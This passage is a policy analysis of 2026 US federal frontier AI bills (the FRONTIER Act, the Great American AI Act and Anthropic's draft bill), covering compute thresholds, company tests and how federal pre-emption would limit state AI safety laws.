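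The bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors, but neither change would cover smaller models. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for frontier safety rules but considers their scope and timing uncertain because President Trump remains in office.

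### The other federal drafts

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could override all three state frontier AI laws. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The sponsors then put the rules on catastrophic risk into the FRONTIER Act and divided most of the rest among 11 other bills. By mid-September none of those had reached the House floor.

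Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* mentions it but gives no thresholds, and the bill's text was not public by late November.

Anthropic has shown members of Congress its own draft AI safety bill. The draft would require developers to test their models and have registered evaluators review them, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary issue an order without going to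 a judge first.

According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to this threshold, arguing that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

He has a good point about compute thresholds used on their own. Training a model with 10^25 operations costs about $14 million at the chip prices used here, which a start-up can pay from one successful funding round, and the price will fall. But the objection is much weaker if the bill keeps the company test from Anthropic's framework. A start-up that trained such a model would then have no duties under the bill until it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year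 on research. Baker Botts attributes that test to the framework, so whether the bill also includes it needs checking.

With the company test, the lower threshold would mostly affect large companies with efficient models. It would keep a leading developer from falling outside the rules by training a better model with less compute, but it would not affect GLM-5.3. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic would have to follow the rules along with its main competitors, and Sacks has made his career investing in start-ups.

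### What federal pre-emption would leave to the states

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosing information about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and reporting incidents. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the sponsors' summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that this matches pre-emption to the functions the Act takes over.

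The pre-emption clause covers the same functions as the federal duties, but more companies. The duties apply only to developers above 10^26 operations, while the clause covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, except a company that only deploys one. Federal law therefore wouldn't require Z.ai to report incidents involving GLM-5.3, and states couldn't require it either. Today's laws already leave this gap, but the clause would stop states from closing it.

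Trahan has proposed changing this through "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws survive, according to her 19 November summary as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She hadn't released the full text by 29 November. Anthropic also plans to narrow the pre-emption wording in its draft. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

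| State rule | July text of the FRONTIER Act | With a federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, with test results sent to the state | Blocked | Allowed if "more protective" |
| Designation that leads to disclosure or an audit | Blocked | Allowed if "more protective" |
| Developer must test its own model but doesn't have to report | Possibly allowed | Probably allowed |
| Whistleblower protection | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
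| Duties on organisations that run agents | Allowed if they put no duties on model development | Allowed |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Screening of DNA orders | Allowed | Allowed |

The third row follows from the bill's wording. Its three areas cover disclosure, review by outsiders and reports to government, but not a developer's own tests. A state could perhaps require a hacking test before release, but would struggle to enforce that rule without seeing the results. The word "new" is also unclear and might protect duties that already exist. Trahan's office expects otherwise. It told Saxena that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

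There is a fair case for one national rule, because fifty different sets of tests would be hardest on small developers, the companies that a wider rule would add. The trade group CCIA estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the group's assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. Even a narrow state law may not satisfy opponents. Utah's HB 286 used the same 10^26 and $500 million tests as California, and the White House still called it "unfixable" before it died in the state senate.

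A floor would also need a clearer test than "more protective". Suppose a state required every developer above 10^24 operations to run a hazard test and file the results, and nothing more. That law would be more protective than federal law for GLM-5.3 but less protective for OpenAI's models, so a court comparing the two laws as a whole could decide either way. Congress could avoid the problem by limiting pre-emption to developers that have duties under the federal Act. OpenAI would then have one national set of rules on disclosure, audits and incidents, and states could still write rules for the developers Congress left out.
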